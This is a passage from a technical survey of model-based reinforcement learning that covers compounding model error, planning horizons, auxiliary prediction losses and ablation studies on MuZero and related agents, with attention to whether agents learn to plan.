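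Lobel and Parr found the cause of this excess. The usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh share of the whole probability at every step, although a prediction that has already gone wrong can't go wrong again. They track the overlap instead, meaning the probability on which the model and the real environment still agree. Each step keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of it, so after t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ. With 5% misplaced per step, that is 77% after five steps, exactly as in the table above. Their bound is

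|V_π(s) − V̂_π(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

This gives a bound of about 50 out of 100 for the model that misplaces 1%, and about 83 for the one that misplaces 5%. Nobody can improve the bound further, because some models reach it. In Lobel and Parr's example, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model wrongly predicts a small chance, at each step, of moving to a state that gives no reward.

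A planner can overrate the policy it picks and underrate the best one, so it loses at most twice the value error. For the model that misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, the value error is 50, so the planner could lose about 100 out of a possible 100, and the bound guarantees almost nothing. With γ = 0.9, the planner could lose at most 1.7 out of a possible 10 using the same model. A small error per step can therefore do far more damage over long horizons than over short ones.

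These are worst cases. A value-equivalent model, like MuZero's, can predict the wrong next state and still rank policies correctly, so planning can succeed even when ε_T is too large for the lemma to guarantee it.

The lemma also assumes that the error is bounded in every state, but an auxiliary loss only reduces error on the states and actions that appear in training. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version for errors measured on such data, with an added term that grows as the policy being evaluated departs from the one that collected the data. The guarantee is therefore weaker when a new planner recommends something the agent wasn't already doing, which is mainly when the planner is useful.

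### How far ahead to look

If errors compound, an agent with a poor model should look less far ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, proved a version of this. They let the planner use its own discount factor γ, which may be smaller than γ_eval, the one that defines the task. A smaller γ makes the planner more short-sighted. If the agent has seen n samples of every action in every state and knows the rewards, then with probability at least 1 − δ its planning loss is at most

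(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) · R_max + 2R_max / (1 − γ)² · √( (1/2n) · log(2|S||A||Π_γ| / δ) )

Here R_max is the largest reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π_γ| is the number of policies that are optimal for at least one set of transition probabilities. The first term is the loss from short-sightedness, which shrinks as γ rises. The second is the loss from planning with an estimated model, which grows as γ rises but shrinks with more data.

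Jiang and colleagues interpret the loss from planning with an estimated model as overfitting. If γ is 0, the planner takes the highest immediate reward, so (barring ties) only one policy can be optimal and errors in the transition model can't mislead it. As γ approaches 1, nearly every policy is optimal for some transition model, and a planner with little data can easily pick one that looks good only because of errors in its model. In their experiments on small random environments, the loss was lowest at an intermediate γ, and the best γ rose as the agent got more data. *POMRL* (2022) found that the best γ also rises when the agent starts with better prior knowledge of the transitions.

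A model's accuracy also varies across states. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to estimate the accumulated model error around each state and to look further ahead where the error was small. It learned more efficiently than the model-based and model-free agents they compared it with.

A fixed planner shows the same trade-off on harder tasks. *HaM-World* varied a planner's horizon on four simulated control tasks without retraining the model. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% worse than at the planner's usual horizon of 6.

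How accurate the model must be also depends on how good the agent is without planning. *Look Before Leap* (2025) compares an agent that looks k steps ahead and then uses its value function with an agent that looks only one step ahead. In its analysis, looking further ahead helps when the value function's error is larger than the model's uncertainty. Training on reward steadily improves the value function of an agent that doesn't plan, so a model that would have helped early in training may be too inaccurate to help by the time it is finished.

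Planning can therefore begin gradually. A one- or two-step search needs a much less accurate model than a ten-step one, and if it increases reward, reward starts to train the model and the search together. Coordination barriers should be highest where shallow planning is useless, as in a Sokoban level where a wrong push makes the level unsolvable but looks harmless until many moves later.

### A toy model of the barrier

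The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any experiment. Let a be the quality of the agent's transition model, b how much the agent relies on its planner (never less than zero), and c the cost of using the planner, including whatever the agent loses by overriding its reflexes. The payoff from planning is

J = b(a − c)

Gradient ascent changes each quantity at the rate at which it raises the payoff:

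da/dt = b  and  db/dt = a − c

Reward improves the model at a rate proportional to the agent's reliance on it, b, and reliance grows only when the model's quality, a, exceeds c. Suppose the model starts out useless and the agent relies on it slightly, with a = 0, b = 0.1 and c = 0.3. Reliance at first falls three times as fast as the model improves, and it reaches zero at about t = 0.35, when a is only about 0.02. The gradient on the model is then zero and the gradient on reliance is still negative, so training has settled on a reactive policy.

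Adding the two equations gives the exact condition for success:

d(a + b − c)/dt = a + b − c

Reward alone succeeds only if a + b starts above c. The difference a + b − c then grows exponentially, and the agent comes to act mainly on its planner. If a + b starts below c, the difference becomes more and more negative until the agent stops relying on its planner. An agent with a useless model can still succeed if it relies on its planner heavily enough from the start, because heavy reliance gives the model a strong gradient. A designer who builds in a fixed search, as in MuZero, in effect holds the reliance b at a high value and removes the barrier.

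Now add an auxiliary loss that pushes the model towards perfect quality, a = 1, whether or not the agent uses it:

da/dt = b + (1 − a)

At first, the model improves eleven times as fast as before. Reliance drops to about 0.05 by about t = 0.33, when the model passes c, and then grows.

The apparently tight timing matters little here because the gradient on b is a − c even when b is zero. If a weaker auxiliary loss let reliance fall to zero, the loss would still improve the model, and reliance would recover once a passed c. Recovery may be harder in a real network, because some common units pass no gradient while they are inactive, and training may reuse unused weights for something else.

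This version of the model assumes that the agent already has a working comparison loop and only has to decide how much to trust it. Let s be the quality of the loop, and suppose that the model and the loop are each useless without the other:

J = b(as − c)

The same auxiliary loss fails if s starts at zero. It still drives a towards 1, but the product as stays close to zero, so reliance runs out at about t = 0.33. By then s has reached only about 0.002, and nothing trains the loop any further. The auxiliary loss is certain to succeed if s starts above c. It can therefore make up for a missing model, but only if some search is already present.

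The barrier can also vanish without any auxiliary loss. Suppose a better model also helps the reactive policy, for instance because knowing that a box in a corner can't move helps the agent avoid pushing one there. This adds a term to the original payoff:

J = b(a − c) + ka  and so  da/dt = b + k

With k = 0.1, reliance still falls to zero at about t = 0.37. But the reactive policy keeps improving the model, so a passes c at about t = 2.8, and reliance then grows from zero. If k is above 0.4, reliance never reaches zero. This still assumes that the reactive policy benefits from every improvement in the model. If the benefit stops before a reaches c, the barrier remains.

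The case for auxiliary losses therefore depends on how much half a planner helps an agent that doesn't yet plan, and on how much of the search is already in place. The model assumes both quantities, but they vary with the task and the network, and only experiments can measure them.

### What self-prediction provably learns

In the toy model, the auxiliary loss pushes the transition model towards perfect accuracy. The existing theorems for latent self-prediction are weaker. Tang and colleagues, who showed why a stop-gradient prevents collapse, also worked out what the encoder learns in a simplified setting. The agent follows a fixed policy π in an environment with finitely many states. The encoder Φ gives each state its own list of k numbers, and a linear predictor predicts the next state's list from the current state's.

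Let P_π be the table of probabilities of moving between states under π. An eigenvector of P_π assigns a number to each state so that one step of the dynamics only rescales the pattern, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. If two large rooms are joined by a narrow door, a pattern that is positive in one room and negative in the other has an eigenvalue close to 1, because a wandering agent usually stays in the same room. Patterns with eigenvalues near zero almost vanish after a step, so they are useless for prediction.

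Tang and colleagues proved that training never reduces the quantity

f(Φ) = Trace( (ΦᵀP_πΦ)ᵀ (ΦᵀP_πΦ) )

which is largest when Φ captures the k patterns whose eigenvalues are furthest from zero. The encoder therefore tends towards the features of a state that best predict later features. The proof needs four assumptions:

- the k features start out at right angles to each other and with length 1;
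- the data cover all states equally;
- the predictor is always optimal for the current encoder;
- P_π is symmetric, so that moving from x to y is as likely as moving from y to x.

Even then, training may not find the best features. In a two-state example from Tang and colleagues, the agent switches state 90% of the time, and an encoder that starts near the less informative eigenvector gets stuck at a point that isn't an eigenvector.

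Symmetry is the assumption that matters most for planning because it excludes every move that the agent can't undo in one step. Thinking ahead is worthwhile in Sokoban because many pushes are irreversible.

P_π averages over the actions that the policy takes, but a planner has to know what each action would do. In *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues (2024) analysed a loss with a separate predictor for each action, which is closer to SPR and other methods in use. They found that this action-conditional loss and the policy-averaged loss select from the same set of patterns but rank them differently. The policy-averaged loss ranks a pattern by the square of its average eigenvalue across actions, while the action-conditional loss ranks it by the average of its squared eigenvalues.

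A pattern that one action preserves and another reverses might have eigenvalues of 0.9 and −0.9. These average to zero, so the pattern scores 0 under the policy-averaged loss, but it scores 0.81 under the action-conditional loss. A pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.5 for both actions scores 0.25 under either loss. An encoder with room for only one of these patterns would therefore keep the first under the action-conditional loss and the second under the policy-averaged loss. Khetarpal and colleagues also proved that the best encoder under the action-conditional loss approximates every action's true transition table as closely as k features allow. In their tests with ordinary neural networks, which fell outside the theorem's conditions, the action-conditional loss did better on three of four gridworld tasks and equally well on the fourth.

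These theorems also assume that the policy chooses all actions equally often, that each action's transition table is symmetric, and that all the tables share the same eigenvectors. Tables that share eigenvectors give the same product in any order, so the last assumption implies that the order of two actions never affects where the agent is likely to end up. In most planning problems, getting the order right is much of the difficulty. Khetarpal and colleagues call some of their assumptions strong and impractical, and they leave planning with the learned dynamics to future work.

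*Bridging State and History Representations* proves a different kind of result, about how the parts fit together. Suppose an agent's representation z predicts the distribution of its next representation z′ exactly, and the agent also knows the optimal value Q(z, a) of every action. Then it can recover the expected reward without ever having trained a reward model:

R(z, a) = Q(z, a) − γ E[ max_a′ Q(z′, a′) ]

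Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from an action's value gives the immediate reward. An agent like SPR, which trains action values and self-prediction together, could therefore end up with a state description, a transition model and a reward model. However, the theorem guarantees all three only once the agent has learned the optimal values. At that point it can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value, so planning with these models would not earn it more reward.

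The paper also shows that the usual squared-error loss trains a model to predict only the average next representation. If an action sends the agent left or right at random, the best prediction under that loss may represent a state between the two that never occurs. In practice, agents train on reward and self-prediction at the same time, but the paper doesn't prove that this converges.

### Agents that can meet many goals

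The results so far derive a model from a loss, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from what an agent can do. They proved that if an agent can meet a wide enough range of multi-step goals, one can work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's policy. The theorem holds regardless of the agent's training or architecture.

The environment must have finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and its rules must not change. The agent receives a goal along with its observations. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action there, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent may fail sometimes, but for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be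 at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Then one can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one given state to another with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When P = 0.5 and the agent has no failures beyond the unavoidable ones, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51. For a fairly unreliable agent, with δ = 0.5, the same accuracy requires a depth of 101.

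To extract the model, one offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot on a slippery floor succeeds in moving forward 70% of the time, and one wants to learn this number from its policy alone. The procedure is:

1. Ask the robot to visit the same spot ten times and try to move forward each time.
2. Let it choose between two goals, to succeed at most r times or to succeed more than r times. Its first action shows which one it has chosen.
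3. Repeat the question for every r from 0 to 10, and note where the choice changes.

A perfect agent picks "more than r" up to r = 6, because the probability of seven or more successes is 65%. At r = 7 it switches to "at most r", which now has a probability of 62%. Subtracting 0.5 from the switch point gives an estimate of 6.5 out of 10, or 65%. More attempts per bet give a finer estimate, so the error shrinks with depth.

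Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that is optimal only for goals it must meet on the next step may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

They tested the extraction in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 for the least trained agents, queried with the shallowest goals, to 0.031 for the most trained agents, queried with deep goals. The extraction worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But these model-based agents had learned a transition model from experience and computed their policies from it, so the experiment does not show that an agent trained without a model will develop one.

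### Why a model in the policy need not mean search

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. For example, an agent could look up its actions in a table that lists the right first action for every goal and history. It would pass every test, and one could extract the transition probabilities from its choices, but it would never predict or compare anything. The table would contain this information because whoever filled it in had done the planning.

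Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem and made this gap easier to see. The extended theorem covers environments that the agent can't fully observe. It also covers agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that chooses between two bets by tossing a coin is always at least half as successful as the best agent, but nothing can be learned from its choices. A further theorem, for deterministic agents in fully observed environments, needs only goals with two alternatives.

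Cifuentes points out that the result for partial observability is odd. It holds even if every state looks the same and the agent can never tell where it is. This is possible because the goals in the proof have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the right state, and moving at random is optimal. The only decision that matters is which bet to take at the start, and for that the agent needs one probability and some arithmetic. An agent can therefore be optimal on the goals that reveal its model without planning a route. If the goals referred to what the agent observes instead of the hidden states, the agent would no longer need to know the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that rewarding speed might also make the theorem false.

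The theorem applies to a finished policy, so it also leaves open most questions about the order in which an agent's parts form. It rules out only that an agent becomes good at many multi-step goals before its policy encodes a model. The model might form long before the competence, as the auxiliary-loss hypothesis proposes, or the two might develop together from reward alone. Richens and colleagues suggest the second as a way for implicit models to emerge, because an agent trained on varied tasks has to learn the environment's rules to do well on all of them. This would correspond to the ka term in the toy model, where reward improves the model before any planner uses it, but only if a partly correct model already earns some reward.

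The theorem also doesn't cover most agents in research on learned planning. A Sokoban agent has only one goal, solving the current level, so it can't be given goals that amount to bets on how often a push will succeed. Sokoban also breaks the requirement that every state be reachable from every other, since a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out.

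## Experiments that add or remove the losses

Researchers can't work out from theory how much a partly learned planner helps an agent that doesn't yet plan, so they have to run ablations. To test whether a loss helps by improving planning, they can add it to two agents, one that runs a fixed search and one that never searches. If both improve by the same amount, better representations are enough to explain the gain.

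### UNREAL's early gains

UNREAL, an agent with losses for reward prediction, pixel control and value replay, scored higher on Atari games than the same agent without those losses. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that it also did well in Labyrinth, a set of 3D mazes. Jaderberg and colleagues found that the losses helped more together than separately.

On three Labyrinth levels they also compared pixel control with two simpler losses, retuning the learning rate and loss weight for each method. Pixel control gave the best results, followed by predicting how the pixels were about to change, and then reconstructing the image.

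This order fits the planning hypothesis and a simpler explanation equally well. Planning could explain it because pixel control concerns the consequences of actions over many steps, while reconstruction doesn't concern consequences at all. The simpler explanation is that learning what it can change on the screen gives an agent better features for any policy, including a reactive one. Any planning would have to happen in UNREAL's recurrent core, and whether it did can't be determined from the scores.

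### The same model with and without a search

Anand and colleagues came closest to the two-agent comparison. They used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. Each agent trained on 500 levels of a game for 30 million frames and then played new levels. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the lowest score the benchmark lists for a game and 1 is the highest.

Anand and colleagues compared MuZero, alone and with each of three auxiliary losses, against three versions of a Q-learning agent. The baseline version used MuZero's code, network and replay of stored experience, but it trained its dynamics function only one step ahead and acted on its value estimates instead of searching. The second trained the dynamics function five steps ahead, as MuZero does, but still did not search. The third added image reconstruction, which also decodes the states that the model predicts and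 so trains the model as well as the encoder.

| Agent | Searches? | Median score on new levels | Range over runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | 0.36 | 0.35–0.37 |
| Q-learning + model | No | 0.45 | 0.44–0.47 |
| Q-learning + model + reconstruction | No | 0.54 | 0.45–0.54 |
| MuZero | Yes | 0.50 | 0.48–0.55 |
| MuZero + reconstruction | Yes | 0.57 | 0.54–0.75 |
| MuZero + contrastive loss | Yes | 0.63 | 0.61–0.65 |
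| MuZero + self-prediction | Yes | 0.64 | 0.57–0.64 |

MuZero beat the Q-learning agent by 0.14. Training a five-step model without using it to plan accounted for 0.09 of that gain, and search accounted for the other 0.05. Reconstruction added 0.09 to the agent without search and 0.07 to MuZero, so on average it helped at least as much without search. The agent with a model and reconstruction but no search also beat plain MuZero. That last result is less certain, because one of that agent's three runs scored only 0.45, no better than the typical run without reconstruction.

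The contrastive and self-predictive losses helped MuZero more. With the contrastive loss, MuZero matched its usual final score after 10 million frames, a third of the data. But Anand and colleagues didn't add either loss to an agent without search, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from planning.

Results also differ widely between games, which the averages don't show. In Jumper, reconstruction raised MuZero from 0.32 to 0.77 and the Q-learning agent with a model from 0.09 to 0.66. The Q-learning agent gained even more without using search, so the improvement seems to come entirely from better representations.

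In Fruitbot, planning does seem to explain the gain. Plain MuZero scored 0.31, less than half of the Q-learning agent's 0.69. Reconstruction raised MuZero to 0.57, but it raised the Q-learning agent with a model only from 0.72 to 0.75. Anand and colleagues think that MuZero's model was poor in games like this and that its errors compounded during search. This is the case below the toy model's threshold, where relying on the learned model does more harm than good. An agent that could adjust how much it relied on search would have learned to ignore it. With the auxiliary loss, MuZero recovered much of the lost score but still did worse than the agents that never searched.

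A more accurate model doesn't always improve an agent's score. Anand and colleagues trained decoders to reconstruct images from agents' internal states in the game Chaser. Plain MuZero's states gave the character's exact position only for the current frame, while those of MuZero with reconstruction also predicted it several frames ahead. Both agents scored 0.24 on new levels. The contrastive and self-predictive losses raised the score to 0.89 in Chaser, but in Dodgeball they lowered it from 0.77 to 0.29 and 0.41 respectively.

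The losses barely helped in Maze, the game among the 16 that most obviously calls for planning a route. All seven agents scored below zero on new levels. MuZero reached 0.58 on its training levels but −0.25 on new ones. Reconstruction raised the score on new levels to −0.19, while self-prediction and the contrastive loss lowered it. These results come from only one game.

### Why the number of levels matters

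Anand and colleagues also varied how many levels each game offered in training. The scores are again for new levels.

| Training levels | MuZero | + contrastive | + reconstruction | + self-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

With 10 levels, the auxiliary losses made little difference, even though all four agents learned their training levels well, scoring around 0.7 on them. The losses probably made little difference because a network can predict what happens in ten levels by memorizing them, whereas predicting hundreds requires general rules that also hold in new levels. The results for 10 and 100 levels come from a single run each, but the gap at 100 levels is large and persists at 500, where there were at least three runs.

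If that explanation is right, a prediction loss produces a reusable transition model only when the training environment is varied enough. Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied tasks also make inner search more useful. Varied training may therefore both make a learned planner worth having and lead auxiliary losses to produce a transition model that the planner can use.

### New tasks with the same physics

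Procgen changes the layout of a level but not the aim of the game, while Meta-World, a benchmark with a simulated robot arm, can change both. In Meta-World's easiest test, only the goal's position changes. MuZero succeeded every time on all three tasks, and the Q-learning agent succeeded at least 97.5% of the time.

In the harder tests, the agents trained on 10 or 45 tasks and then faced tasks with new reward functions. The arm moves as it did before, so a transition model should still apply, and this ought to be the ideal setting for an agent that plans with a learned model.

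| Success on new tasks, without further training | After 10 training tasks | After 45 training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| MuZero | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| MuZero + reconstruction | 25.0% | 18.5% |
| MuZero + contrastive loss | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| MuZero + self-prediction | 17.8% | 16.0% |

MuZero beat the Q-learning agent, but the auxiliary losses either didn't help or made performance worse. The contrastive and self-predictive losses also lowered success on the 10 training tasks from 97.6% to 78.1% and 82.5%, respectively, so they interfered with learning even before the agents moved to new tasks. When the agents trained for another 10 million frames on the new tasks, the auxiliary losses still brought no clear benefit.

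Anand and colleagues suggest several causes. The model was trained only on data from the training tasks, and its losses may have favoured features that mattered for those tasks. The agent also had to discover what the new task rewarded, which it couldn't learn from a transition model. Of the five parts of a planner, the agent had a transition model but no scorer for the new task, and the model was of little use by itself.

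### What MuZero's search contributes

Anand and colleagues mostly varied the losses, while Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues varied the use of search in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). MuZero's search computes the targets that the policy network learns to imitate, chooses actions during training, and chooses actions at test time. Hamrick and colleagues switched these three uses on and off in eight tasks and measured performance on a scale where 0 is an untrained network and 100 is full MuZero.

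An agent that looked only one step ahead for its targets, and otherwise acted from its policy network, reached a median of 46.7. Using search only to compute the targets gave 68.5, and using it only to choose training actions gave 66.7. With both, the median was 90.3, even though the agent didn't search at test time. Some of the improvement over 46.7 may come from a stronger prediction loss rather than from search, because the one-step agent trained its model to predict a single step and the others trained theirs to predict five.

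| Task | Search for targets only | Search for training actions only | Both, but no search at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0 | 28 | 33 |
| 9×9 Go | 49 | 35 | 56 |
| Humanoid | 77 | 86 | 88 |
| Sokoban | 69 | 0 | 88 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46 | 58 | 93 |
| Cheetah | 89 | 76 | 95 |
| Minipacman | 68 | 105 | 97 |
| Hero | 92 | 109 | 100 |

The difference between the last column and 100 is the gain from searching at test time. It is small in most tasks but large in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a double pendulum upright. In a separate evaluation of fully trained agents, which excluded Go, test-time search added a median of 7.4 percentage points. With 625 simulations per move, compared with 10 to 50 in training, the median fell 4.7 points below its usual level, possibly because model errors compounded. Replacing the learned model with the true simulator added only about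 2 points.

In Sokoban, full MuZero solved 97% of levels, and the policy network without search at test time still solved 85%. As with MuZero's Atari results, we can't tell from the score whether the network compares moves internally or just recognizes good ones.

Hamrick and colleagues also limited the depth of the search during training, while keeping the number of simulations the same. Depth made little difference in most tasks. Deeper searches did better in Sokoban and Go, but even there a two-step search gave reasonable results. In Minipacman, deeper searches did worse.

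This is evidence that shallow planning can help in Sokoban, even though a fatal push may look harmless until many moves later. A two-step search uses a value function to score the positions it reaches, and a trained value function can recognize a stuck box without playing out the consequences. The barrier to planning may therefore be lower than the game's long solutions suggest, as long as the agent already has a good value function, which many model-free agents learn anyway. However, the two-step search in this experiment was fixed, so the result doesn't show that an agent would learn to do such a search through training.

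Hamrick and colleagues also added a loss for reconstructing present and future observations to MuZero in five of the tasks. The agents started learning sooner in all of them except Humanoid. Final scores hardly changed except in Acrobot, where the agent that searched only to compute its targets had never learned to earn any reward, but learned to do so with the extra loss. Acrobot gives a reward only when the pendulum is nearly upright, so an agent that never gets there has no rewards to predict. MuZero's own losses then provide little signal for training its model, but the reconstruction loss still provides one.

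Of these experiments, the Acrobot result comes closest to what the hypothesis predicts. The agent didn't form a usable model from reward alone, but it did when an auxiliary loss was added, and it then began to learn the task. Better features might explain part of the change, and the search was built in by the designers rather than learned.

### When prediction helps an agent that doesn't plan

Fang and Stachenfeld (2023), in *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain*, studied an agent with very little capacity for planning. It had to reach a hidden reward from any starting point in an 8×8 grid. An encoder turned a picture of the grid into a representation, a short list of numbers. One small head used this to compute action values, and another used it to predict the next representation. The agent had no memory in this task and didn't use its predictions to act.

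With a long enough list, every version of the agent learned the task, but the version with the prediction loss learned it fastest. When Fang and Stachenfeld shortened the list, the predictive version could still learn the task at sizes where the others fell behind. A loss that only pushed the representations of different positions apart didn't have this effect. Without any auxiliary loss, more of the encoder's units stayed inactive and different positions remained harder to tell apart, which is a partial form of collapse.

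They then moved the reward, froze the encoder and retrained only the value head. Agents that had learned to predict further ahead found the new goal sooner, probably because their representations captured the layout of the whole grid and not just which squares were neighbours.

The advantage of the prediction loss disappeared as the outcomes of moves became more random. When Fang and Stachenfeld kept the goal but scrambled which squares led to which, agents with the prediction loss relearned more slowly than agents with only the loss that pushed positions apart. The slowdown was greater when agents had followed their own policy more closely, and moved at random less, during training.

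With a frozen encoder and a small value head, this agent adapted quickly to a moved goal and struggled when the map changed. An agent that planned with a learned map would do the same, so researchers who find this pattern in a larger agent can't take it as a sign of planning. Fang and Stachenfeld make a similar point about the hippocampus, a brain region that neuroscientists often link to planning. Its predictions could help other regions learn even if the brain never used them to plan.

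The effect of prediction is much less consistent on harder control tasks. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues, 2025) introduced REPPO, an algorithm for training simulated robots, and tested the effect of removing each of its components. Removing the self-prediction loss made little difference on average when each round of training used 131,072 steps of experience, but hurt performance more with 32,768. The loss was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. Voelcker and colleagues conjecture that it preserves useful information when rewards are uninformative, and interferes with learning when rewards alone provide enough guidance.

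REPPO's prediction loss also can't be helping by building a transition model inside the policy, the network that chooses actions. The loss trains only the critic, a separate network that estimates the value of actions. The critic guides the policy's training, but no gradient from the prediction loss reaches the policy's weights.

Prediction losses can also hurt performance when an agent does plan. In *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026), a planner reached a goal less often when its encoder was trained on both a prediction loss and a value loss than when the encoder was trained on the value loss alone.

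### Agents that keep the losses and drop the planner

If most of the benefit lies in the representation, a designer should be able to keep the model-based losses and drop planning. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent called MR.Q. Its encoder learns to predict the reward, the next representation and whether the episode ends, over several steps. Separate value and policy networks learn from the encoder's output. The agent does not search or train on imagined experience.

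Their argument for why this should work starts from a simple linear case. Let z be the representation of a state and action, written as a row of numbers. Suppose that the reward is z·w_r and that the next representation is zW, where w_r and W are learned weights. Following the agent's policy from there, the rewards after one step, two steps and so on are zWw_r, zW²w_r and so on. The value is their discounted sum:

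Q = z · (w_r + γWw_r + γ²W²w_r + …)

The bracket doesn't depend on z, so it is one fixed list of weights. An agent with such features can compute the value with a single multiplication, without rolling the model forward when it acts. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that ordinary value learning on the same features arrives at the same answer, and that the errors in predicting the reward and the next representation bound the error in the value.

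A loss that trains a good model can therefore make a good reactive policy easier to learn and reduce the need for a planner. The proof explains why predictive features help, but it doesn't fully explain how MR.Q uses them. When Fujimoto and colleagues replaced MR.Q's value network with a linear one, its scores fell sharply on all four benchmarks.

MR.Q used one set of hyperparameters across 118 environments and did best on both versions of the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated movement tasks. On these tasks it beat DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model. DreamerV3 did better on Atari, but it had 40 times as many parameters as MR.Q. These agents differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning.

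The ablations are cleaner. Removing the model-based losses and training the encoder on value alone lowered the score in all four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Scale | Without model-based losses | Predicting only one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym locomotion | 1 = a standard model-free agent | −0.56 | +0.07 |
| Control Suite, joint positions | 1 = maximum reward | −0.19 | −0.01 |
| Control Suite, images | 1 = maximum reward | −0.07 | −0.04 |
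| Atari | 1 = human performance | −0.78 | −0.33 |

MR.Q does no search, so none of these drops in performance can be due to worse planning by a fixed search. In the three control benchmarks, predicting one step ahead worked nearly as well as predicting several steps, or slightly better. A planner would usually need the longer predictions, but learning features for a value function apparently doesn't require them, at least outside Atari.

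Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that the representation may be the most valuable part of model-based learning, even in agents that plan. They add that common benchmarks may be too simple to show the benefits of search, and that they didn't design MR.Q for hard exploration or tasks that require memory. Hamrick and colleagues reached a similar view of the benchmarks after finding that search at test time helped much only in Acrobot and Go. An ablation on a task where planning hardly helps can't show whether auxiliary losses make planning easier to learn.

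### Why a score can't reveal a learned planner

A higher score doesn't prove that an agent has begun to plan. An agent could also begin to plan with no change in its score, if its network replaced good heuristics with an equally good search.

Most of these agents were also unlikely to learn to search. MuZero already had a search, so learning another would have helped it less. Most of the other networks had no recurrent memory, one of the features that Hubinger and colleagues expect to make search easier to learn. UNREAL had recurrent memory, but its published gains are in scores, which don't show whether it learned to search.

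*An investigation of model-free planning* used a more specific behavioural test, which measured whether a recurrent agent does better with extra time to compute before it acts. A network that searches could use that time to improve its plan, whereas a purely reactive policy shouldn't gain much from it. None of the ablations above combined this test with adding or removing a prediction loss.

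## Experiments that plan with the learned model

An auxiliary loss can support planning only if a planner can use what the loss trains. Researchers can test this by running a fixed search on the learned model and checking whether it finds good actions. They can then remove the fixed search but keep the model, and see whether the agent learns to search on its own.

### How MuZero's model handles unfamiliar plans

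MuZero trains its model only on sequences of moves that the agent actually made. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how accurate such a model is for other moves. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and saved copies of each agent during training. For any sequence of h actions, they compared the rewards it earned in the real environment with the rewards r̂ that the model predicted:

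error = | Σ_{k=0}^{h−1} γᵏ r_{t+k} − Σ_{k=0}^{h−1} γᵏ r̂_{t+k} |

The error for the agent's own policy was close to zero over a few steps but grew with the horizon, even within the 5 or 10 steps that training covered. The model was therefore not fully value-equivalent even for the policy that collected its data.

He and colleagues then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern seemed to strengthen with training, possibly because the policy became more deterministic.

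They also used each saved model to evaluate the policies the same agent had at other points in training. Each model was most accurate for the policy the agent had when the model was saved. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were very inaccurate for the agent's later policies. This limits planning, because a planner can't move to a better policy if its model doesn't show that the policy is better. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where the five-step horizon may have been too short for the policies to earn different rewards.

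### What the policy prior does for the search

At each position z, MuZero's tree search tries the action a with the highest value of

Q(z, a) + c · π(a | z) · √(Σ_b N(z, b)) / (1 + N(z, a))

Q is the action's average score so far, N counts how often the search has tried each action, and c is a weight that changes slowly. π, the policy prior, is the probability that the policy network gives the action. The search rarely tries an action with a low prior unless its score is already high.

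He et al. compared this guided search with a "free search" that gave every action the same prior. They ran both on the learned model and on the true rules of the environment. To make the result depend on the model, they also removed the value network and scored positions by playing random moves inside the model.

Free search on the learned model worked somewhat in Cart Pole, though far worse than on the true rules, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Guided search did better. With enough simulations, it improved on the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than it did with the true rules. In Breakout, extra simulations helped guided search, but it never beat the policy network.

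The test used longer plans than MuZero normally does, up to 128 steps in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout, with models trained to predict only 10 and 5 steps ahead, respectively. MuZero's search outperformed its policy network throughout training in all three games when it used the value network, although some of that gain may come from the value network and not the model.

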